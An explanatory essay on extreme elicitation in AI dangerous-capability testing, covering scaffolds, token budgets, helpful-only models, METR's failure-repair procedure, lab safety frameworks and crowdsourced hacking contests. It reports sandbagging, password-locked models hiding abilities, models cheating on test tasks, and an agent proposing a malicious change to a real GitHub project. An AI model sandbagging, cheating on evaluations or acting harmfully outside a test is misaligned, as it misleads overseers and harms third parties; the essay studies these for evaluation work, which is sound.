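# Extreme elicitation in AI model evaluation, and whether ordinary users can reach the capabilities it reveals

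## What elicitation is and why one model gets different scores

In AI testing, elicitation is the work people do after a model's training to bring out its best performance on a task. It ranges from rewording a question to training the model further. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind apps such as ChatGPT, which take in and produce text. Companies and governments test them to learn what they can do, especially whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The scores depend heavily on how the testers set up the model, as well as on the model itself.

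CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) on finding and exploiting flaws in software. On the benchmark's original form in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime put the same model inside better software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use the case to argue that a low score is weak evidence of a model's limits.

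The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under an ordinary setup and its score under stronger elicitation. Here it is 66 percentage points, or 95 if several attempts count. The gap depends on which two setups are chosen, so a figure for it can't be interpreted without knowing both.

### The vocabulary of a test

The software that Naptime added is a scaffold, a program around a model that lets the model act in steps, use tools, keep notes and check its work. Without one, a language model takes in one piece of text and returns another, which works poorly for tasks that involve trial and error.

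Models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text. A short English word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. A token budget is the amount of text a model may process, including its own reasoning, before the testers stop a run. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a typical published budget is a million tokens per problem.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples or tasks, such as several thousand worked algebra problems. It requires either access that most users lack or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

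Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can obtain. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes protections trained into the model and real-time checks, and says ChatGPT may refuse some higher-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Testers inside AI laboratories can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. Such a model would try to answer, for example, a question about a dangerous virus that the public version would decline, so testers can judge the quality of the answer.

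Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. If 30% of one group finish a task with the model and 20% of a similar group finish it without the model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

### Three quantities under one name

People use "capability" to mean at least three things: what a model can do under the best known setup, what it does by default, and what a person achieves with it.

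For GPT-4 Turbo and those software flaws, Naptime's 71% (or 100%) is an estimate of the first, and CyberSecEval's 5% is closer to the second. Both are standalone scores, meaning the model did the task with no human user involved. Neither measures how many of the flaws a student with a ChatGPT account would have exploited in an afternoon, which can only be learned by testing students with the app.

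A person's result can be higher or lower than the default score. A novice may leave out an important detail, or accept a wrong answer because it reads well. An expert may notice the error and ask the model to try again. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, makes a similar point about malicious users, who differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the output, and their access to computing power.

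A model's best known result also depends on the date. Naptime's result became the best known figure for that model when the project published it, but the model was just as able to produce it the week before.

### A laboratory run beside a chat session

The table below compares the two situations. Most of the laboratory column comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study that ran up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. The rows on refusals and on the person's skill follow March 2024 guidelines from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The chat column describes the free version of ChatGPT in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and its help page on models.

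| Condition | Laboratory test run | Ordinary user's chat session | How the difference moves the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A leading model at a high reasoning setting, sometimes before its public release | Luna, the lowest-cost model of its family | A stronger model solves more tasks before any elicitation begins. |
| Instructions | A prepared prompt, with reminders to refine the answer or try a different approach | Whatever the user types | Vague or missing instructions produce failures that have nothing to do with ability. |
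| Tools | A command line and Python, on tasks that need a computer | Web search, data analysis and file uploads, some with usage limits | A model that can run its own code can find and repair its own mistakes. |
| Token budget | 5 million to 100 million tokens per run | One reply, somewhat longer if the user selects "Think" | A small budget can end the work before the model reaches a solution. |
| Number of attempts | Five separate runs per task, with up to 999 submissions in each | As many as the user has patience for | Every extra attempt is another chance to succeed. |
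| Feedback | In some runs, the software reports whether each submitted answer is correct | The user's own opinion of the answer | News that an answer is wrong keeps the search going. |
| Refusals | Testers treat a refusal as a fault to fix, or use a helpful-only model | All safeguards are on | A refused task scores zero, whatever the model could have done. |
| Skill of the person | Evaluators who read the records of failed runs and repair the setup | No training in evaluation | A skilled person removes obstacles that a beginner takes for the model's limits. |

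Some of these differences are large. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, nearly 80 times as many. When a run passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, and the run continued. When a free user's conversation fills up, ChatGPT may also offer a summary in a new chat, but OpenAI cautions that it may leave out an earlier instruction, and the user has to notice the omission.

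Ordinary users do have some advantages over the laboratory, though. The AISI team gave its models no tools on Humanity's Last Exam or on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while anyone with a free ChatGPT account can have the model search the web. A person in a chat can also change direction halfway, supply a missing fact, or decide that a partial answer will do. The AISI team deliberately kept its setup simple because it wanted methods that anyone could repeat on any benchmark, and it describes its results as a lower bound on what elicitation can reach.

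Somebody else picks most of the settings an ordinary user gets. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that Luna would become the default for free users, with a button for harder questions, while paying users would get a slider for how much the model thinks. The Decoder's news report on the change, *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, doubts that more controls will help, since users had largely ignored the earlier menu for switching models. Professional testers use the developer interface, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a context window of about a million tokens.

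Readers therefore need to know the setup behind a score, but published research often omits it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that without such details, a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration. I think they are right, and that a failure reported in an older paper also means little without the settings.

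### Where the concern came from

Elicitation became a safety question because people kept finding new abilities in finished models. In 2020 researchers showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did much better on some tasks when the prompt contained a few solved examples. In 2022 others found that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the examples showed the reasoning step by step. Another team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a web browser, and its answers to factual questions improved. By April 2023 AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AutoGPT was a scaffold that had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, store them and carry them out.

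A test at release would have missed any gains that such methods added later. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure those gains. Ten points on a mathematics test isn't the same size of improvement as ten points on a reading test, so they converted every gain into a common unit, the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

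The compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of an enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt, in terms of training computation. Suppose a model is trained efficiently with an amount of computation C, then scored with and without the enhancement. If C′ is the estimated computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the benchmark score as much as a training run five times larger would have.

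Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

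Where no such pair of models existed, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Training a second model to check each step of a mathematical solution added 8 percentage points compared with checking only final answers. In the same paper, using about 200 times more training computation added 20 points. The estimated gain from checking each step is therefore equivalent to using about 8 times more training computation (200 raised to the power 8/20).

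Most of the enhancements came out above 5 and some above 20. People often quote this as "five to twenty times", and AISI gives the figure in that form. That makes it look like a measured range, but many of the numbers are minimums. The enhancements took little compute to add. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, though some methods needed about 100 times more compute to produce each answer.

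The team that made the estimate lists several weaknesses in it. Some of the larger comparison models had not been trained efficiently, which makes them too easy to beat. Step-by-step prompting gave a gain of about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks with one family of models, but noticeably less when the team repeated the calculation with newer models. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it works best. The ratio also becomes very large where extra training barely helps. For one combination of techniques on one mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1,200,000, and the team warns that some of these figures look implausible. The gains from several techniques also cannot be multiplied together, since they probably overlap.

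All of this describes models from 2023 or earlier. Users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but now they can turn it on with a button in a free app. The number helps explain why people began to worry, but I wouldn't use it to estimate the gap today.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a model's ability on a task is the highest score it could reach under any setup. Each test tries only one setup or a few. A genuine success in any of them shows that the model has the ability, even if it fails later tests. If the model fails, it may still score higher in a setup that nobody has tried. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full ability.

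A success may not be genuine. The model may have seen the solution during training or guessed luckily, or the scoring program may have a bug. Generous setups add other ways to get a false success. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions when they ran Humanity's Last Exam, presumably because a model with 999 submissions and a report after each could work through the options. Even a genuine success may not carry over to other tasks. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same source, but that score may not carry over to real networks, which aren't drawn from that source.

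Failures have more causes. The METR guidelines call some failures "spurious", meaning that a small fix would remove them and that they reveal nothing about underlying ability. For example, the test software may cut off half the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. The model may also submit an answer without checking it, or give up, with most of its token budget unused. METR tells evaluators to fix such faults and run the task again, or to count the run as a success. It treats other failures as real, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or losing track of information from earlier in the task. Some habits fall in between because they help on one task and hurt on another. A model that checks every step, for instance, may run out of tokens before it finishes. METR presents this scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested, and the categories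 are not sharply separated. Losing track of earlier information looked like a limit of the model in early 2024, but a better scaffold can fix some of it.

One failed prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. The evidence is much stronger if a skilled team has fine-tuned the model, built tools for the task, read through every failed run and still failed. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and would ideally have a second team try. Davidson and colleagues also propose a margin for error, so that developers take precautions at a lower level of measured ability than the one that worries them. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy worked roughly this way, and counted a task as passed if the model managed it one time in ten.

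What evaluators can conclude from a model's failure on a test also depends on the threat they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failure can be informative about misuse if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers, which they think is achievable against amateurs but doubtful against a state. A failure gives little reassurance about an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

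For ordinary users, the asymmetry nearly reverses. If professionals with a hundred million tokens and no refusals can't get a model to do something, a person with the free app very probably can't either, unless that person brings the missing skill. If the professionals succeed, the model has the ability, but someone at home may or may not be able to reach it.

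## Choosing whose abilities the test should represent

Before picking a prompt or a token budget, an evaluator has to choose a reference user, the person or group whose use of the model the test should represent. To learn what customers will get, a company should test the model the way customers use it, at default settings and with the safeguards on. The company needs a different test to learn whether a criminal gang could misuse the model, because the gang may write its own software and keep trying for months.

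Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities usually assume a user much more capable than the average customer. There are good reasons for this assumption and a serious case against it.

### Why evaluators test an enhanced model

METR wants a score to represent what people could get from a model after a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than from the model as the developer supplies it. This is partly because a thief, an employee of the laboratory or anyone who downloads an open-weight model could fine-tune it or build better software around it.

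Even if the developer keeps the model secure, a popular product has many users, and METR points out that they may try many different approaches. If N people independently seek a certain dangerous result, and each has a chance p of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 in 10,000, a team of 50 typical users would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a method, while 100,000 users would almost certainly find one. Real users copy each other, so their attempts aren't independent, but copying also lets one person's success reach thousands of others. A small test team can make up for its size only with more skill and computing power.

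METR's remaining reason is that outside evaluators may suspect a company of adjusting its model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do if the evaluators actively try to bring the ability out. METR suggests that evaluators check their methods on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods can't recover this known ability, they would probably miss one that a developer had hidden.

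The model might also do worse in a test than in real use, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, lets testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a cautiously high estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

### When nobody can recall the model

If a company runs a model on its own computers and someone discovers a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, the company can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters) or a thief copies them, whoever has them can keep using that version and apply any technique that people invent later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that people with the weights may be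 able to remove the safeguards.

The reference user for an open-weight model is therefore partly a future user, who may have better tools than anyone has today. GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software flaws once the Naptime project had written a better scaffold for it. OpenAI could have reacted because it kept that model on its own servers. If the weights had been public, the same scaffold would have worked with every copy. Such improvements also cost little compared with the original training, so a group that could never have trained the model may be able to afford to improve it.

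Testers can't apply techniques that don't exist yet, but they can fine-tune the model themselves and leave a margin for techniques developed later. OpenAI calls for fine-tuning in its tests if it plans to release the weights, and it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. It also promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its models. Reassessment helps most while the company still controls the model, because once the weights are published, a worrying result comes too late to change the decision to release them.

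OpenAI may also have to repeat its assessment if it changes how people can use an existing model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it, because the reference user can then do more with the same model.

### How a test team stands in for an attacker

Evaluators can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins, usually their own engineers and some outside specialists. The stand-ins must be at least as capable and well resourced as the attackers they represent for their failure to show that the risk is limited.

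Let S(x) be the best result that someone with resources x could achieve, where x covers access to the model, skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject, money and time. If extra resources never make the best result worse, and the testers have at least as much of every resource as the attackers, then S(attackers) ≤ S(testers). If the testers have less of any one resource, this conclusion no longer follows. For example, highly skilled software engineers with two weeks and no biologist can't represent a biologist with a year, however large their computing budget.

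A test can also understate S(testers), the best the testers could do, because it records only what they did. METR recommends using a second team, which can reveal such a shortfall.

Even well-funded testers can miss techniques available to amateurs. Anthropic (2026) records in the public log of its safety policy that in October 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning prompts and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). Step-by-step prompting had been public for two years, and any hobbyist could have used it. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantially underestimating its models' abilities was low, and began tracking such gaps. In the same review, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

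Google DeepMind assumes that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, so it concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research. As a leading AI company, it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder than it does at using models to speed up that research, so it may treat its own rate of progress as evidence. It has no comparable experience to draw on when assessing whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

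### The case for a realistic attacker

If highly skilled testers stand in for malicious users and succeed at a task, the test shows that people with that level of skill can do it. Critics of extreme elicitation can fairly ask how useful that result is if nobody who wants to cause harm is similarly skilled.

People who can elicit a model's full capabilities often need them least. A state weapons programme already has specialists, so a model that works at their level may add little. A novice would gain far more, but can't build the scaffold or recognise a wrong answer. A score that assumes both expert elicitation and a novice's need for help may therefore not represent any real user. Google DeepMind uses a similar argument when it recommends how securely to store its models. The groups that would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium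 resources, and the company thinks they are unlikely to be especially capable of stealing a model.

Extreme elicitation also has no natural stopping point. A tester can always add another tool, a specialist who corrects the model's mistakes, or fine-tuning on problems almost identical to those in the test. At some stage the tester is supplying the ability instead of revealing it. Even METR, a leading advocate of enhanced testing, aims for "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" in its guidelines. Deciding where to stop requires judging what real people would plausibly do.

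Planning around a capability that no user reaches can lead companies to protect the wrong thing. Suppose a model completes a worrying laboratory-planning task only with custom software and a hundred million tokens, and the company then makes its app refuse most questions on the subject. Students and nurses lose useful help, while a group able to reproduce the test could use an open-weight model instead. The effort spent on the filter might have done more good against ordinary fraud. Companies do weigh the drawbacks of strong protection. Google DeepMind argues that the highest levels of security are probably not worth the harm to innovation for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, in part because defenders will be able to automate their work too.

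Many readers who see a headline that an AI system can break into a well-defended network may also think that anyone with the app can do it. If every new model crosses the danger threshold when testers push it as hard as they can, and no visible harm follows, officials and the public will learn to discount the warnings, including one that deserves attention.

### The reply, and testing several kinds of user

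Defenders of extreme elicitation can answer that a "realistic attacker" is a guess about people the evaluators don't know, and that the guess soon goes out of date. Using a published scaffold, as many people did with AutoGPT in 2023, takes much less expertise than building a good one. A test designed around what a typical amateur can do this year may therefore underestimate what one can do next year.

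Overestimating a model's danger can also be easier to correct than underestimating it. A company that overestimates the danger can later remove an unnecessary filter, but if it underestimates the danger of a model whose weights it has published, it can't take them back. This argument is strong for open-weight models and weaker for hosted ones, where the company can correct either mistake.

Companies can also consider realism at a later step. Google DeepMind first estimates what a model could contribute to harm without protections. It then estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which may include considering how widely it will release the model, what similar models already offer and how often people have attempted such misuse. OpenAI likewise separates measuring a model's full capabilities from judging how likely harm is once the model is in use. If the testers had already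 assumed a weak attacker, the people who judge the safeguards might count that weakness a second time.

That separation addresses the concern about misdirected safeguards well, provided the company carries out the second step. It does less to reduce public alarm, because the score from the first step is the one that appears in headlines.

As a middle position, evaluators can test several kinds of user and report which kind each result represents. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to judge what different kinds of malicious actor could do with a model. It makes sense to start with the team that has the most resources. If that team fails after a serious effort, there is little point in testing teams with fewer resources. If it succeeds, the evaluators can take away the custom software, then the specialist, then most of the budget, and see when the team starts to fail. They then know which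 resource an attacker would need.

Automated tests are quick to repeat, but a study with human volunteers can take months, and some companies now release new models every few weeks. In practice, evaluators will run such studies on a few models and have to infer the results for others.

### What the current rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and following a code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only that chapter, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.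 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with powers that include demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, and to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples of these methods include fine-tuning and changes to computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

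The requirement for state-of-the-art methods seems to rule out amateur-level testing, though a company might read "match" as permitting it because its likely misusers are amateurs. The clause about expected use also brings in ordinary customers. If a company sells its model with a web browser and a coding tool, a test without those tools would presumably not satisfy that clause.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to fully defining the reference user. The company's evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model (a description of who might cause harm and how) could extract. Testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. They aim for the high end of what attackers might do and adjust the test to the access attackers would have.

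That method is in some tension with the danger levels OpenAI has set. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. Few novices would build the best available scaffold, so testing with one could make a model look more dangerous in their hands than it is. OpenAI can follow its automated tests with slower studies, including laboratory work and specialist reviews, which might catch this error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability but that a passing score doesn't establish that the model has it. OpenAI has nevertheless treated some models as having crossed the threshold when it couldn't rule out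 the ability.

A model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached this level "with the right tools and access" (*Path to Astra*). That finding applies to the model with those tools and that access, and someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account may have neither. A few weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they work.

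Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, addresses the question mainly by naming kinds of people in its danger thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. It says it has in mind the sorts of teams that real attackers could realistically have. For AI systems that could automate research, it recommends protection even against users backed by the most powerful states, and against a developer's own staff. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its evidence and reasoning in a report every three to six months, so readers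 have to look there to find out how hard the testers tried.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, ties elicitation to particular scenarios. The company's testers try to apply the scaffolds, computing power and other additions that suit each threat, so that they assess both the model alone and the systems people will probably build with it.

The companies also measure an attacker's gain against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A model could therefore give the same person a large gain on the same task by OpenAI's measure and very little by Anthropic's.

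### One model, three tests

Suppose a company runs its new model on its own servers and wants to know whether the model could help someone take over an office network. The evaluators build a simulated network and test three kinds of attacker. All the figures below are invented.

| What the test grants | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 volunteers with basic technical training and no security experience | Teams of five security professionals | The company's best engineers, with outside specialists |
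| Access to the model | The standard app | The developer interface, with a scaffold the team builds itself | The weights, as if a state had stolen them |
| Safeguards | All on | A helpful-only model, in case a real group got past the refusals | None |
| Fine-tuning | No | Only if the company offers it to customers | Yes |
| Money for computing | One month's subscription | $50,000 | Several million dollars |
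| Time | Two weeks | Three months | As long as the release schedule allows |

The small group's setup doesn't test whether such a group could get past the safeguards, so the evaluators should test that separately. They might also give the helpful-only model to a second set of novices to find out how much of the first set's failure was due to refusals.

The state test is the least faithful of the three. A real state could assign more specialists for longer, so the result is only a lower bound on what a state could do, and the company should allow a wide margin. The novice test can be very realistic today, but new software may soon make it obsolete.

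For each kind of attacker, the evaluators also run a comparison group without the model. Suppose the model raises the share of attempts that succeed from 1% to 4% for novices, from 30% to 65% for small groups and from 85% to 92% for the state. A company that published only the 92% ceiling would be telling the truth about the model, but readers would not see that the uplift is only 7 percentage points for the state, compared with 35 for small groups. Supporters of realistic testing would expect this pattern, although success rates may understate the state's gain, because the model might also let its specialists attack a hundred networks at the same time.

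The novices' uplift is the smallest, at 3 points, but there may be many more of them. The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the uplift. If 10,000 novices, 100 small groups and 5 states each made one attempt, the model would add about 300 successes by novices, 35 by small groups and fewer than one by states. The harm from each success could differ enormously. The number of people who would try is the hardest figure to estimate, and an elicitation test doesn't measure it. The company would have to estimate it from crime records, intelligence about hostile groups and what people already attempt with its products.

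If the company then published the weights, the novice test would immediately be out of date, because a novice could download a ready-made scaffold and a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to stop refusing. Even though the novices had learned nothing new, their success rate might rise from 4% to 10%, in which case the same 10,000 attempts would produce 900 extra successes instead of 300.

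## Improving results with prompts, tools and agent software

A novice who downloads a ready-made scaffold benefits from other people's work on improving a model's results without changing its parameters. That work consists of better instructions, worked examples, tools, software that keeps a long task on track, and setups where several copies of the model check one another. Each technique removes a different obstacle, so evaluators have to find out why a model is failing before choosing among them.

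### What each technique fixes

Instructions can give a model information it may otherwise lack, such as today's date, how the test software works or how much of its token budget is left. METR treats such gaps as faults that a few standard lines in the prompt can fix. Instructions can also correct habits that suit a chat assistant but not a test, such as doing half the job and suggesting that someone else finish it, or waiting for approval when no one is there to give it.

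Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. They help when the model could do the task but has misinterpreted the requirements.

Tools help a model with tasks it does badly by writing text alone. It can use Python to calculate exactly, a search engine to find facts from after its training, and a command line to run its own program and read the error message. Tools also let a model affect things outside the test. In July, during an AISI test, an agent (a model working inside a scaffold) proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, and the institute stopped all related evaluations.

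Scaffolds help with long tasks. A simple and common design, ReAct, has the model take one action, look at the result and choose the next. After enough steps, the record of the work no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the software has to shorten the record. This is hard because the summary must be short enough to free up space without losing too much information.

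One instance of a model can catch mistakes that another makes. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR (2026) uses, one instance suggests a strategy before every action, others propose actions, and different instances rate the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated action. This helps little when all the instances share a misunderstanding.

AISI found that people applied elicitation methods inconsistently and that these methods often transferred poorly between models and tasks. Its elicitation checklist therefore treats the work as a series of experiments. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and guard against test material leaking into their development work. They report both failed and successful techniques so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. They should also fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try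 every prompting technique that could help. AISI regards the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change with experience.

### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's 2024 guidelines are more specific about what to do when the model fails. Evaluators need two sets of tasks, a development set to practise on and a test set that they leave alone until the end. They then work in this order:

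1. They give the model the best scaffold and tools available, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of managing long tasks. If they have several versions, they use the one that scores highest.
2. They run the model on the development tasks, find the most important causes of failure, try to remove them, and run it again. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and with all other major types. They can also stop after working through the five biggest causes, if new types of failure keep appearing.
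3. They run the model on the test tasks, read every run that fell short of the best possible score, and write down why.
4. They repair the spurious failures, along with any other types they decided beforehand to patch. For each one, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point where it went wrong, or count the run as a success. All remaining failures stand.

The result depends on how evaluators classify failures. METR treats a failure as spurious and due to habit if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a bad habit, which a line in the prompt may correct, but a model whose estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low probably lacks the skill of judging difficulty.

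An invented example shows how much can depend on these decisions. A model completes 20 of the 50 tasks in a test set. The evaluators read the 30 failures and classify 10 as spurious, 14 as real and 6 as trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. In 6 of the spurious cases, the software had cut off part of the instructions. In the other 4, the model had stopped to ask permission from a human who wasn't there.

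| What the evaluators do with the failures | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Fix and rerun the 10 spurious ones, of which 7 now pass | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| Count all 10 spurious ones as successes | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Fix and rerun the trade-offs as well, of which 4 now pass | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Count all 16 spurious and trade-off failures as successes | 36 of 50 | 72% |

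The guidelines permit every row except the top one, if the evaluators decided in advance to patch those trade-offs. A report that gives only "62%" or "72%" would therefore omit information the reader needs.

Luck can also affect the reruns. Suppose the model had a 30% chance of passing each of the ten tasks with spurious failures even without a repair. About three would pass on a second try, and the evaluators would wrongly attribute those passes to the repair. They could check for this by also rerunning the 20 successes, since some may fail the second time. METR's rules mainly guard against scores that are too low, because a developer may want its model to look weak. If removing or repeating runs lowers the total significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

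Some patterns in the results should make evaluators suspicious of the whole test. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. In METR's example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, which may mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the software sometimes crashes. METR also advises trying the whole procedure on a familiar model first. A third party can later read the records and check that the evaluators classified each remaining failure correctly.

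### What METR does now

METR presented its 2024 scheme as informed guesswork, but its routine still follows the same basic order, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026. Staff choose a scaffold using a small development set and adjust it to remove spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in total. The page does not cover trade-offs, the five biggest causes or counting failed runs as successes.

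METR now spends much of its effort checking whether successes are genuine. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the test software breaks and tasks need repair.

METR's newest evaluations use fewer or messier tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. With so few tasks, an undetected bug in one can invalidate a fifth of the evidence.

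In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Failures like this are harder to diagnose than a program that won't run, because the model may lack judgement, or nobody may have told it what METR's researchers find useful.

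### What outsiders found in 2025

Even a careful team has a limited number of ideas, so evaluators can extend METR's suggestion of a second team and invite anyone who wants to compete. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried this in March 2025 at two "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

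The smaller contest had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges over 48 hours. The best AI agent came 20th, in the top 5%, and four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, so Palisade had underestimated its own agent as well as the others. The larger contest, with 8,129 registered teams and 62 challenges, was harder for the agents. The best solved 20 and came 859th, roughly in the top 10%. But many registered teams solved no challenges. Among teams that solved at least one, the best agent was in the top 13% in the smaller contest and the top 21% in the larger one.

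The full cost was more than the $7,500 in prize money. The makers of CAI, the highest-placed agent at both events, had spent about 500 hours designing it, or $25,000 of work at $50 an hour. Another entrant, Imperturbable, solved the same 19 challenges in the smaller contest after 17 hours of work. Most of its maker's changes to the prompts stopped the model from guessing the answer, made it inspect the problem before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools it could use more easily. The smaller contest had only 20 challenges, too few to show whether CAI's extra hours had made it more capable.

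Palisade's entries also show that a good scaffold can work well on only a narrow range of tasks. Its version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but only 5 of 62 in the second. About two thirds of the later challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade hadn't built its software to do.

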